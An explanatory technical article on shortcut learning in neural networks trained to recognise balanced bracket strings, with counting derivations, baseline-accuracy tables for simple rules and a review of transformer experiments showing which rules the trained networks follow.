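# Shortcut learning in neural sequence models: how a network can pass a formal-language test without learning the language

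## The bracket task and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning occurs when a trained neural network scores well by following a simpler rule than its designers intended, then fails on inputs where the two rules give different answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard description, and most of its examples come from image recognition. A classifier that correctly labels cows on grass, for instance, may fail on a cow at the beach. Nobody can write down the full rule for recognizing a cow, so people have to judge case by case whether the network has gone wrong.

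Formal languages remove that difficulty. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) defines an alphabet as a finite set of symbols, a string as a finite sequence of those symbols, and a formal language as a set of strings, possibly infinite. An exact rule determines whether each string is in the language. For the languages discussed here, a short program can label any string without error, so a researcher can check a network's answer on any string.

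### Balanced strings

The running example is Dyck-1, the language of balanced strings with one type of bracket. A string is in the language if it passes two tests. The equal-count test requires the whole string to have as many opening as closing brackets. The prefix test requires that no initial part of the string has more closing than opening brackets. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, write $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ for the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The equal-count test is then $o(n) = c(n)$, and the prefix test is $o(j) \ge c(j)$ for every $j$ from 1 to $n$.

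To run both tests by hand, you go through the string from left to right, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. In a balanced string, the running total never drops below zero and ends at zero.

| String | Running total | Equal-count test | Prefix test | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | pass | pass | yes |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | pass | fail, at the first symbol | no |
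| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | pass | fail, at the third symbol | no |
| `(()` | 1, 2, 1 | fail | pass | no |

The last row is there because it fails the other way round: neither test can stand in for the other.

The hand procedure is also a complete algorithm. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) notes that a single unbounded counter is enough to recognise this language. A network has a correct solution if it rejects as soon as the total falls below zero and otherwise accepts when the total at the end is zero. A shortcut can use the same counter but check it only at the end. This applies the equal-count test alone, so the network will accept `))((`.

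With several bracket types, counting is no longer enough, even with a separate counter for each type. In `([)]`, the round and square brackets each balance, but the pairs cross. To catch this, a recogniser has to remember the most recent bracket still open, and it usually does so with a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack, and when it meets a closing bracket, it checks that the matching one is on top and removes it. *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) treats this need for a stack as what separates Dyck-1 from its relatives with more bracket types. With one type, all the items on the stack are identical, so the only information in it is its height, which a counter can track.

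*Beyond the Stack* (2024), by the student team dinner pool, trained a small transformer to classify bracket strings. The team expected it to simulate a stack and concluded that it had adopted an "unconventional counting-based strategy" as a workaround. Counting is a perfectly good method for one bracket type, but the count they describe is worrying because the network classes strings with a final total of zero as balanced.

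### The networks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a string one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called its state, and at each step it computes a new state $h_t = R(x_t, h_{t-1})$ from the incoming symbol and the old state. After the last symbol, a small classifier turns the final state into an answer. In the simplest version, a function squeezes every number in the state into the range from −1 to 1. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that this gives the network only a narrow range to count in and makes the counting unstable.

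The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with an added memory cell. At each step it computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the cell's old content stays and how much new content enters. When both gates equal 1, the update is $c_t = c_{t-1} + \tilde{c}_t$. If the new content $\tilde{c}_t$ is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, the cell then holds the running total from the table.

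A transformer takes in the whole string at once instead of carrying a state from symbol to symbol. In each layer, every position collects a weighted average of information from other positions. This operation is called attention, and a layer usually runs several copies of it, called attention heads, in parallel. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) describe the usual way to turn a transformer into a recogniser, which is to add an output layer that computes a yes/no probability from a single position, most often the last. Many transformers also have a mask that lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions.

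It is less obvious how a transformer, whose attention takes averages, could check brackets exactly. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, give a program that does this and prove that the program can be converted into a masked transformer that works on strings of any length. The program works as follows.

1. At every position, count the opening brackets so far and the closing brackets so far.
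2. Mark the position as a violation if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones.
3. At the end, count the violations.
4. Accept if there are none and the two totals are equal.

A head that spreads its attention evenly over the positions so far computes the fraction of them that are opening brackets, rather than the number. This is sufficient because comparing the fractions of opening and closing brackets at the same position gives the same result as comparing their counts. The construction carries out the prefix test and the equal-count test at all positions in parallel. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

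### Two task formats, two kinds of accuracy

In recognition, the network reads a whole string and gives one answer, in or out. In next-symbol prediction, it predicts at each position which symbols could legally come next. For balanced strings, an opening bracket is always legal, and a closing bracket is legal exactly when the running total is above zero. Suzgun and colleagues trained their counting networks on next-symbol prediction, using only balanced strings. They then turned the predictions into a single answer by accepting a string if the network got every position right. Language modelling is similar to next-symbol prediction, but the network assigns a probability to each possible next symbol.

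A recogniser gets only one bit of information per training string. In the next-symbol format, the network gets information at every step about whether the total is zero, which is most of what it needs for the prefix test.

A good score in one format therefore need not carry over to another. Some earlier researchers tested LSTMs on strings with several bracket types by removing the final closing bracket and asking the network to supply it. The networks did almost perfectly. But as Suzgun and colleagues observe in their paper on memory-augmented networks, a separate counter for each bracket type solves this task perfectly, because only one type still has an open bracket and the network can identify it without tracking how the brackets nest. Format may also affect how architectures compare. An earlier study had networks compute an output instead of accepting or rejecting strings, and found that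 transformers struggled and recurrent networks excelled on the language of binary strings whose first and last symbols match. Butoi and colleagues found the opposite order with recognisers. The networks in the two studies also differed in other ways, so the format may not explain all of the reversal, but it is a good reason to check which format was used when someone claims that a network learned a language.

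In-distribution accuracy is the score on new strings drawn by the same procedure as the training strings, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the score on strings drawn by a different procedure. The test strings may differ in length, as when Butoi and colleagues trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. They may also differ in structure. Li and colleagues built a training set of a million strings, half of them balanced and half with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They left out every string that has equal numbers in an invalid order, such as `))((`, and kept 1,000 strings of that kind for a separate test. The equal-count test and the full definition of balance therefore agree on every training string. *Patterning* (2026), which reuses this design, notes that a network can reach perfect training accuracy by implementing either rule, and only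 testing on the left-out strings can show which one it has.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. They reach this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules, and the bracket task has an example for each stage. Most rules, such as "accept any string that contains an opening bracket", do not fit the training data. Some, such as a lookup table, fit the training strings but fail on fresh strings from the same source. Shortcuts pass on those fresh strings too, and fail only when the source changes. The equal-count test is a shortcut on the training set of Li and colleagues. The rule that remains is the intended solution, which here means applying both tests.

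When judging trained networks, it helps to define a shortcut broadly, as a rule that gives the right answer on most or all of the training distribution but differs from the language's definition on other strings. For example, the first-symbol rule answers "balanced" if a string begins with an opening bracket and "unbalanced" otherwise. On the same data, it gets every balanced string right but only half of the unbalanced ones. That would not be a top score, but a network can still rely on the rule for part of its score.

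Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on the intended language. The equal-count test exactly defines a different language, the set of all strings with equal numbers of the two brackets, so Li and colleagues treat it as a valid rule and use "heuristic" only for the first-symbol rule. If the training data fit both languages, the network could not have learned from them which one its designers wanted.

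The first-symbol rule is flawed, but the feature it uses is relevant to balance. A string that begins with a closing bracket fails the prefix test at length one, and nothing later can repair it, so rejecting it is always correct. The rule therefore doesn't fit the definition in a recent survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), under which a model takes a shortcut when it relies on spurious features instead of relevant ones, as when it identifies waterbirds by the water behind them.

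The first-symbol rule makes mistakes only on strings it accepts. Every balanced string begins with an opening bracket, so the rule is right to reject any string that doesn't. But beginning with an opening bracket is only a necessary condition for balance, and the rule treats it as sufficient, without checking the rest of the string. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same error in image classifiers that label a cat as an elephant when it has an elephant's skin texture. Texture is an important attribute of an animal, but the classifiers treat it as sufficient to identify one.

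A rule of this kind therefore never rejects a balanced string, and its only mistakes are accepting unbalanced ones. The behaviour that dinner pool calls cheating is answering "unbalanced" for strings that have a final total of zero but start with a closing bracket. Those answers are correct, so on their own they are not evidence of a fault. The strings that can reveal a fault are those that have a final total of zero and start with an opening bracket but go wrong later.

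Checking more necessary conditions rules out more unbalanced strings, but not all of them. A balanced string must also end with a closing bracket and have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Of the 64 possible strings of length six, 20 have equal numbers, and six of those begin with an opening bracket and end with a closing one. Five of the six are balanced. The other is `())(()`. At shorter lengths, no unbalanced string meets all three conditions, so a network that learned only these conditions would make no mistakes on very short strings. Its accuracy on longer strings would depend on how often the data contained strings like `())(()`.

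### Other things that can look like a shortcut

Memorisation is storing the training strings instead of a rule. Testing on ordinary held-out strings should expose memorisation, but a shortcut passes this test. The test is weaker when strings are short. There are only 16,796 balanced strings of length 20, so a large training set may contain nearly all of them, and a supposedly new test string may be a repeat. Suzgun and colleagues kept their networks to fewer than ten hidden units partly to prevent memorisation. With a fixed maximum length, a complete table of strings would recognise the language exactly, because a length limit makes every language finite, as Strobl and colleagues remark. This is one reason theorists insist on strings of unbounded length.

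A shortcut fails on a whole class of strings that one can describe in advance. By contrast, no simple property of a string predicts random errors, and another training run with a different seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices) tends to produce errors on different strings.

Some systematic errors do not come from a shortcut. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, with up to 100 of each. It generalised well up to 256 of each, but beyond that it began to reject correct strings and accept strings with one b too many. Its counter was slightly off, as if it added 0.99 for one symbol and subtracted 0.98 for the other, and the error grew with length. The network used the right method but carried it out imprecisely. A bracket network with the same defect would fail on long strings but correctly reject `))((`, whereas one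 that checks only the final total wrongly accepts it.

A network may also learn an exact algorithm that the designer did not expect, such as a counter instead of a stack, or the violation-counting program of Yang and Chiang. If its answers agree with the definition on every string, it has not taken a shortcut in the sense used here, however odd its internal computation looks. Work on finite automata also uses "shortcut" in a different sense, for a parallel computation that reaches the result of a step-by-step process in far fewer sequential steps and may be exact.

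## Calculating what simple rules score on the data

A high score shows that a network has learned the language only if no simpler rule can reach the same score. For balanced strings, you can calculate what simpler rules would score before training a network, by counting the strings each rule gets wrong. The figures below are for strings of length 20, and a computer can check them all by going through every string of that length.

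### Counting the strings

Each of the 20 positions holds one of two brackets, so there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ strings. A string passes the equal-count test if exactly 10 of its positions hold an opening bracket. There are $\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$ ways to choose those 10 positions.

It is easiest to start by counting the equal-count strings that fail the prefix test. Let the length be $2n$, so that $n$ is now the number of brackets of each kind. Each failing string has a first position where its running total reaches −1. Swapping opening and closing brackets after that position gives a string with $n-1$ opening and $n+1$ closing brackets. This is because the part up to that position has one extra closing bracket, and the rest, which had one extra opening bracket, now has one extra closing bracket too. For example, `())(()` becomes `())))(`.

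The mapping also works in reverse. In any string with $n-1$ opening and $n+1$ closing brackets, the running total reaches −1 at some point. Flipping every bracket after the first such point gives a string with equal counts that fails the prefix test. The two sets are therefore the same size, $\binom{2n}{n-1}$, which is $\binom{20}{9} = 167{,}960$ at length 20.

Subtracting the failures leaves $184{,}756 - 167{,}960 = 16{,}796$ balanced strings, or about one string in 62. The general formula is

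$$C_n = \binom{2n}{n} - \binom{2n}{n-1} = \frac{1}{n+1}\binom{2n}{n},$$

and the numbers $C_n$ are the Catalan numbers.

### Five rules on three datasets

The simplest rule to score answers "unbalanced" for every string. The other four rules check only necessary conditions for balance, so they make mistakes only on unbalanced strings. Each of these four rules has accuracy $1 - qe$, where $q$ is the share of strings in the dataset that are unbalanced and $e$ is the share of those that the rule accepts.

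To find $e$, count the strings that the rule accepts and subtract the 16,796 balanced ones:

- The first-symbol rule accepts half of all strings, which is 524,288. Of these, 507,492 are unbalanced.
- The equal-count test accepts 184,756 strings, of which 167,960 are unbalanced.
- If a string must have equal counts and also begin with an opening bracket, the other 19 positions must hold nine opening brackets. There are $\binom{19}{9} = 92{,}378$ such strings, of which 75,582 are unbalanced.
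- If it must also end with a closing bracket, 18 positions remain for the nine opening brackets. There are $\binom{18}{9} = 48{,}620$ such strings, of which 31,824 are unbalanced.

The table gives each rule's accuracy on three datasets. The first consists of strings sampled uniformly from all strings of length 20. In the other two, half the strings are balanced. In one of these, the unbalanced half is sampled at random from all unbalanced strings, and in the other, only from those with equal counts.

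| Rule | Uniform random strings | Half balanced, half random unbalanced | Half balanced, half equal-count unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unbalanced" | 98.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| First symbol | 51.6% | 75.4% | 77.5% |
| Equal count | 84.0% | 91.9% | 50.0% |
| Equal count and first symbol | 92.8% | 96.3% | 77.5% |
| Equal count, first symbol and closing last symbol | 97.0% | 98.5% | 90.5% |

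On uniform random strings, the constant answer "unbalanced" scores higher than every other rule in the table. A network could reach 98% on these strings without using its input, and a test set of 1,000 of them would contain only about 16 balanced ones.

A rule that gives the same answer for every string can score almost perfectly when a language has very few members of the tested length. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) reports that all its networks scored at least 99.9% on 1,000 samples from each of several lengths up to 28. One of its languages contains only the strings made up entirely of 1s, so it has a single member of length 28. On 1,000 different strings of that length, a network that always answered "not in the language" would make at most one mistake and score at least 99.9%. The networks had also labelled every training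 string correctly, so they may well have learned more than the constant answer, but the test score at length 28 could not have shown this for the all-1s language.

Making half the strings balanced lowers the constant answer's score to 50%, but the other rules still do well. Only 16.3% of random unbalanced strings have equal counts, so the equal-count test gets all of the balanced half right and 83.7% of the other half, for a total score of 91.9%. Adding the two end conditions raises the score to 98.5%. A network that learned the full definition would score only 1.5 percentage points higher than one that checked those three conditions.

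*Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (2023) describes the same difficulty with a more complex language. In pilot experiments, transformers failed to learn it as a yes/no task, apparently because they picked up spurious statistical cues. Using equal numbers of positive and negative examples did not rule out the wrong rules.

In the last column, every unbalanced string has equal counts, so the equal-count test accepts every string and scores 50%. For the same reason, adding that test to the first-symbol rule leaves its score at 77.5%. A rule that checks both end conditions still scores 90.5%. It wrongly accepts 18.9% of the unbalanced half, including strings such as `())(()`.

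These figures hold only for length 20. As length increases, a smaller share of random unbalanced strings have equal counts, so the equal-count test correctly rejects more of them. At length 100, on the half-balanced dataset with random unbalanced strings, the equal-count test scores 96.1% and the rule with all three conditions scores 99.1%. A 99% target is above every rule's score in the table at length 20, but it is too low at length 100. It is also too low at length 6, where the three-condition rule scores 99.2% and its only mistake is accepting `())(()`.

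### Why 55% of equal-count unbalanced strings begin with a closing bracket

The first-symbol rule scores above 75% in the last column because more than half of the equal-count unbalanced strings begin with a closing bracket. By symmetry, exactly half of all equal-count strings do, which is $\frac{1}{2}\binom{2n}{n}$ strings. All of them are unbalanced. The balanced strings all begin with an opening bracket, so leaving them out shrinks only the other half. The number of equal-count unbalanced strings is

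$$\binom{2n}{n} - \frac{1}{n+1}\binom{2n}{n} = \frac{n}{n+1}\binom{2n}{n},$$

and the share that begin with a closing bracket is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\binom{2n}{n}}{\tfrac{n}{n+1}\binom{2n}{n}} = \frac{n+1}{2n}.$$

The share is 11/20, or 55%, at length 20. At length 4 it is 75%, because only the last of the four strings `))((`, `)()(`, `)(()` and `())(` begins with an opening bracket. The share falls towards 50% as strings get longer.

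Li and colleagues report that the share is about 55% in their test set of equal-count unbalanced strings. This matches the figure for length 20, even though their strings range in length from 2 to 40. They choose each length as $2 + 2B$, where $B$ is the number of heads in 19 tosses of a fair coin, and the average of $(n+1)/(2n)$ over lengths chosen this way is also 55%. They then discard repeated strings, which removes some of the short ones but changes the average only slightly.

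The formula therefore predicts that a network following the first-symbol rule would score about 55% on this test set, where the correct answer is always "unbalanced". The equal-count test would score 0% and the full definition 100%. A score near 55% only suggests that the network follows the first-symbol rule, because another rule could get the same score by making mistakes on different strings. You would still have to check that the network's answers change with the first symbol.

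On Li and colleagues' training data, the first-symbol rule scores 75% and the equal-count test scores 100%. The researchers kept only networks with at least 99% accuracy on this kind of data, so the first-symbol rule alone can't explain all of a network's answers there, but the equal-count test could.

### How making unbalanced strings can create a shortcut

Random unbalanced strings often look very different from balanced ones, so researchers commonly make some unbalanced strings by altering balanced ones. The altered strings look harder to classify, but whether they are depends on how they were altered.

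Flipping one bracket in a balanced string, from opening to closing or the reverse, raises one count by one and lowers the other by one. The counts were equal before the flip, so they now differ by two. If every unbalanced string in the dataset comes from a single flip, the equal-count test scores 100%. A network can then fit the data without learning the prefix test, even though the two classes may look almost identical to a person.

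dinner pool made unbalanced strings in roughly this way. The team's random data contained too many strings with shallow nesting, so the students changed a single character in balanced strings of various depths. This evened out the depths. But with one bracket type, changing, deleting or adding a single bracket always makes the counts unequal, so the equal-count test would get every one of these strings right. The random edits that Butoi and colleagues use to make negative examples for many languages would have the same weakness here whenever they made only one edit.

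Swapping two brackets keeps the counts equal, so the equal-count test accepts every string made this way. But a swap often leaves the string balanced. Swapping two brackets of the same kind changes nothing, and swapping a closing bracket with a later opening one can only raise the running total. Swapping an opening bracket with a later closing one lowers the total between them, but the string stays balanced if that total was high enough. At length 20, each of the 16,796 balanced strings has 190 possible swaps, or 3,191,240 in all. Only 695,860 of these, about 22%, produce an unbalanced string.

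If you labelled every swapped string "unbalanced", most of those labels would be wrong. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019), which also made unbalanced strings by mutating balanced ones, notes that a mutation can produce another balanced string. The remedy is to run the exact test on each altered string and, if it is still balanced, either correct the label or draw again.

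The next table compares the two methods. Half the strings in each dataset are balanced. The other half come from a single random flip in one dataset and a single random swap in the other, which includes only swaps that produce an unbalanced string.

| Rule | Unbalanced half made by one flip | Unbalanced half made by one swap |
|---|---|---|
| Always "unbalanced" | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| First symbol | 52.5% | 62.1% |
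| Equal count | 100% | 50.0% |
| Equal count and first symbol | 100% | 62.1% |
| Equal count, first symbol and closing last symbol | 100% | 72.9% |

These rules also score lower on swapped strings than on a random sample of equal-count unbalanced strings, where the last rule scored 90.5%. A single swap often leaves both ends of the string unchanged, so checking the ends catches fewer unbalanced strings.

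Flips are still useful in a mixture, because two flips in opposite directions have the same effect as a swap. A dataset that varies the number of flips will therefore contain some unbalanced strings with equal counts. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, combine random strings with balanced ones, apply random numbers of swaps and flips to some of them, and label the results afterwards. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) uses the same method. Two thirds of the strings start balanced, and a quarter of those are left unchanged. At least a sixth of the dataset is therefore balanced, so the constant answer can score at most about 83%. The scores of the other rules depend on how many swaps and flips each string receives, so it is easier to run the rules on the generated strings than to derive a formula.

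For some languages, every efficient way of generating examples leaves a shortcut. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) proves this for a specially constructed language that is NP-hard, which means that deciding membership is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. When any efficient procedure generates labelled examples of this language, the first bit of each sufficiently long string matches the label with high probability. A classifier that reads only that bit would score almost perfectly on these strings, even though deciding membership is extremely hard in general.

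### Baselines for rules that nobody listed

A list of simple rules contains only the ones somebody thought of, so a partly trained network can serve as a further baseline. It may learn regularities missing from the list.

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained some LSTMs in full and trained only the final classifier in others, leaving the recurrent part at its random initial weights. One of their languages consists of strings of a's, then b's, then c's, with the same number of each. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, tested on lengths from 41 to 500, and averaged the results over ten seeds.

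| Negative strings | Whole LSTM trained | Only the classifier trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Within a limited number of edits of a correct string | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Correct order, slightly wrong counts | 74.4% | 74.5% |

With random negatives, a network whose recurrent part had learned nothing about the language scored 93.1%, so the trained network's 99.3% is weak evidence that it could count. When the negatives had slightly wrong counts, training the whole network gave no advantage on average. Scores varied a lot between seeds, though, and the best fully trained LSTM scored 87.5% on those strings, against 75.6% for the best one with only its classifier trained.

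Zhong and Andreas make a similar comparison for balanced strings. When they trained only the output layer of a transformer, the median accuracy over ten runs was 92.3%, the same as for fully trained transformers of the same width. They suggest that poor training settings held the fully trained ones back. Scoring the equal-count test on the same strings would show whether that rule also gets 92.3%.

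A baseline network with a random interior is not always limited to simple rules. When Zhong and Andreas trained the input layer as well as the output layer and left everything between them random, the median rose to 100%. The fairest baseline therefore trains only the output layer.

### Setting the accuracy target

Before training a network, you can go through the following steps.

1. Work out the score of the constant answer, which is the share of the larger class.
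2. List the necessary conditions that are easy to check. For balanced strings, these include the three conditions scored above. If the dataset mixes odd and even lengths, add even length to the list, since no balanced string has an odd length. Li and colleagues and *Patterning* avoid this cue by using only even lengths.
3. Score each condition and each combination on the dataset, separately for each length if the lengths vary. Adding a necessary condition can never lower the score, because it only turns wrong acceptances into correct rejections. The full combination therefore gives the highest score of any rule on the list except possibly the constant answer. The other scores are still useful later, if a network stops improving at one of them.
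4. Set the accuracy target above the highest of these scores, by more than chance could explain. On 1,000 test strings, a rule with a true accuracy of 98.5% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so it will quite often reach 99% by luck. With 10,000 strings, the standard error is about 0.12 points, and a 99% target is much safer.
5. If a simple rule scores 100%, or so close to it that no useful target fits above it, change the data and score the rules again.

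The last step is to add unbalanced strings that the best simple rule accepts. At length 20, there are 31,824 unbalanced strings that have equal counts, begin with an opening bracket and end with a closing one. Suppose half the dataset is balanced strings, a quarter is random unbalanced strings and a quarter is drawn from those 31,824. The accuracy of the rule with all three conditions then falls from 98.5% to 74.2%, and that of the equal-count test falls from 91.9% to 70.9%. A 98% target, which was too low for the original dataset, is well above the score of every rule in the table on the new one.

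## Which rules trained networks follow on bracket strings

Researchers can work out which simple rules could pass a test by calculating the rules' scores. To find out which rule a network has learned, they have to train it and check its output on strings for which the rules give different answers.

### A student report of cheating

In 2024 the student team dinner pool reported that a transformer had learned to "cheat" on strings that begin with a closing bracket. The students first trained small transformers of various sizes to label bracket strings as balanced or unbalanced, expecting them to simulate a stack. They then switched to the data described earlier, with unbalanced strings made by changing one character of a balanced string. Finally, they sorted strings by "count", the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, and compared the network's performance across counts.

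The network classed strings with a count of zero as balanced, except those that begin with a closing bracket, which it always labelled "unbalanced". This behaviour matches a rule scored in the previous section, which accepts a string if it has equal counts and begins with an opening bracket. Like the equal-count test alone, this rule would classify every string in the second phase's data correctly.

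The evidence for all this is thin. The team's write-up is a blog post that gives no accuracies, dataset sizes or number of training runs, and has no working link to the full report. Most importantly, it doesn't report how often the network accepted zero-count strings that begin correctly and go wrong later, such as `())(()`.

The students mainly concluded that the transformer had failed to simulate a stack. Even with full data, this would not show that it had failed to learn the language, because a counter is enough for one bracket type.

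### 270 transformers trained on ambiguous data

Li and colleagues ran a much larger experiment using the training data described earlier, where the equal-count test and the full definition of balance agree on every string. The million training examples were 200,000 distinct strings, each shown five times. The test set held 1,000 strings that have equal counts but fail the prefix test.

The networks were small masked transformers that gave their answer at a marker placed after the last bracket. The researchers varied three settings:

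- the number of layers (one, two or three)
- the number of attention heads per layer (two or four)
- the strength of weight decay (zero, 0.001 or 0.01)

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, so weights that don't help reduce the error tend toward zero. The researchers trained 15 networks for each of the 18 combinations of the three settings, or 270 in all. The 15 networks came from pairing each of five seeds for the initial weights with each of three seeds for the order of the training strings.

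Every network reached at least 99% accuracy in-distribution, but scores on the test set ranged from 0% to 100%. Every string in the test set is unbalanced, so a network's score there is the share of strings it rejects.

| Layers | Networks | Scored 0% (equal-count test) | Scored 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

In total, 66 networks accepted all 1,000 strings, exactly as the equal-count test would. Only three rejected all 1,000, as the definition requires. Someone who knew only the in-distribution accuracy of these networks and picked one at random would have had about a one in 90 chance of getting one that made no mistakes on the test set.

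Li and colleagues also plotted the networks so that those with similar answers to the test strings lay close together, and the networks formed three groups. One group followed the equal-count test, and another scored high and came close to following the full definition. The networks in the third group gave nearly identical answers and scored about 55%, as the formula in the previous section predicts for the first-symbol rule. Their individual answers confirmed that they followed this rule, since they accepted test strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the others.

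A network can score high on this test without following the nesting rule. The most common score among two-layer networks was around 90%, so a typical one wrongly accepted roughly 100 incorrectly nested strings. A rule that requires only equal counts, an opening bracket at the start and a closing bracket at the end would score about 81% on such strings at length 20. When Li and colleagues traced how rules developed over training, they counted a network as having settled on correct nesting if its test score stayed at 80% or above, a threshold that this three-condition rule could just pass, and on the equal-count test if its score stayed at 20% or below. Only 53% of the networks met either criterion. Many of the rest had fitted the training data without following any single rule consistently on the test strings.

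### Why a network can follow the first-symbol rule only on the test set

All the networks in the first-symbol group were among the 30 with one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues give the group's size as 18 in one place and 12 in another, so it included between 40% and 60% of those 30.

These networks scored at least 99% on in-distribution data, where the first-symbol rule scores only 75%, so they must have been using something else as well. That seems to contradict their behaviour on the test set, where they answered as if only the first symbol mattered.

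A single fixed rule can produce both behaviours. Let $s$ be +1 if the string begins with an opening bracket and −1 if it begins with a closing one, and suppose the network accepts a string when the following score is positive:

$$s - 50\,\frac{|o(n) - c(n)|}{n}$$

The strings have even lengths of at most 40. If the counts are unequal, they differ by at least 2, so the second term is at least $50 \times 2/40 = 2.5$. That outweighs $s$, so the network rejects the string whatever its first symbol is. If the counts are equal, the second term is zero and the first symbol determines the output.

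In the training data, every string with equal counts is balanced and so begins with an opening bracket. The formula therefore classifies all the training strings correctly. In the test set, every string has equal counts, so the formula gives the same answers as the first-symbol rule. The formula is another way of writing the combined rule that fits dinner pool's description. Its numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has extracted such a formula from these networks, but it shows that a network can behave this way without detecting which dataset a string came from.

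### The leftover-circuit hypothesis

The formula doesn't explain why a network would learn the first-symbol term. Replacing $s$ with the constant 1 gives the equal-count test, which fits the training data just as well.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from an earlier stage of training. On their account, the network develops a small circuit that responds to the first symbol, and later learns to suppress it on in-distribution strings. The suppression doesn't extend to the test strings, where this circuit, which they call vestigial, still determines the answer.

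They offer two kinds of evidence. The first is the effect of weight decay, which should remove a circuit that no longer helps. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay ended at 0% on the test set, and none of them followed the first-symbol rule.

One-layer networks that ended up following the equal-count test often went through periods during training when they scored about 55% on the test set. The researchers had saved copies of the networks at five points in training and looked at the copies' individual answers. One-layer copies that scored between 54% and 56% almost always answered according to the first symbol.

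This evidence is consistent with the hypothesis but does not establish it. Only overall scores are available between the saved copies, and a score near 55% can have another cause. Two- and three-layer networks also passed through that range, but their saved copies did not follow the first-symbol rule.

The training histories also start too late to show where the circuit came from, because the plot of one-layer networks omits every point at which in-distribution accuracy was below 99%. If a network had once relied on the first symbol for ordinary strings as well, its in-distribution accuracy at that time should have been near 75%, so the plot would omit that period. The plot shows that first-symbol behaviour can appear and disappear after a network has fitted its data, but not that it survives from an earlier stage.

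The effect of weight decay is also weak evidence of when the first-symbol component formed. Weight decay shrinks any component that the network doesn't need, whether it formed early or late, so its effect on these networks suggests that the component was unnecessary for fitting the training data. Li and colleagues still describe the circuit as hypothetical in their revised paper. To settle the matter, someone would have to find it inside an early copy of a network and follow it through training.

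Removing the component did not bring these networks closer to learning the language. In one-layer networks, weight decay produced a simpler rule that made more mistakes on the test set.

### Why one layer of averaging gives the equal-count test

None of the 90 one-layer networks followed a rule close to the full definition of a balanced string. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why. Its hand-built transformer for balanced strings uses two layers.

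The construction follows the same plan as the violation-counting program described earlier. It represents each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, so a first-layer head with evenly spread attention computes, at position $i$, the average

$$\frac{o(i) - c(i)}{i}.$$

Count each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. The average value is then the running total divided by the number of symbols so far. If a share $p$ of the brackets are opening ones, this average is $2p - 1$, which is zero only when $p$ is one half. A single layer of averaging therefore gives the last position all the information the equal-count test needs.

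An even average ignores order, so its value at the last position doesn't help with the prefix test. The strings `(())` and `))((` both average zero there. Their averages differ at earlier positions, where they are negative whenever the running total is below zero.

Yang and colleagues collect this information in two further steps. After the first round of attention, a small calculation at each position turns a negative average into a positive violation signal and any other average into zero. A head in the second layer then averages these signals. If the result at the last position is above zero, the string failed the prefix test at some position. The table shows the construction applied to the string `())(()`.

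| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| Running total | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First average | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Violation signal | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second average | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 | 1/15 | 1/18 |

In the last column, the first average is 0, so the string passes the equal-count test. The second average is 1/18, so the string fails the prefix test.

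In a one-layer network, the last position cannot collect the violation signals, because all positions perform their attention step at the same time, on the raw symbols. The violation signal at position 3 exists only after that step, so moving it to the last position would require a second attention step.

This explains why the simple construction needs two layers, but it doesn't prove that every one-layer network must fail on strings of up to 40 brackets. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves a related limit for strings with two bracket types. Even if the nesting is never more than two deep, a one-layer transformer that recognises such strings needs a width that grows in proportion to their length. The proof doesn't cover strings with one bracket type.

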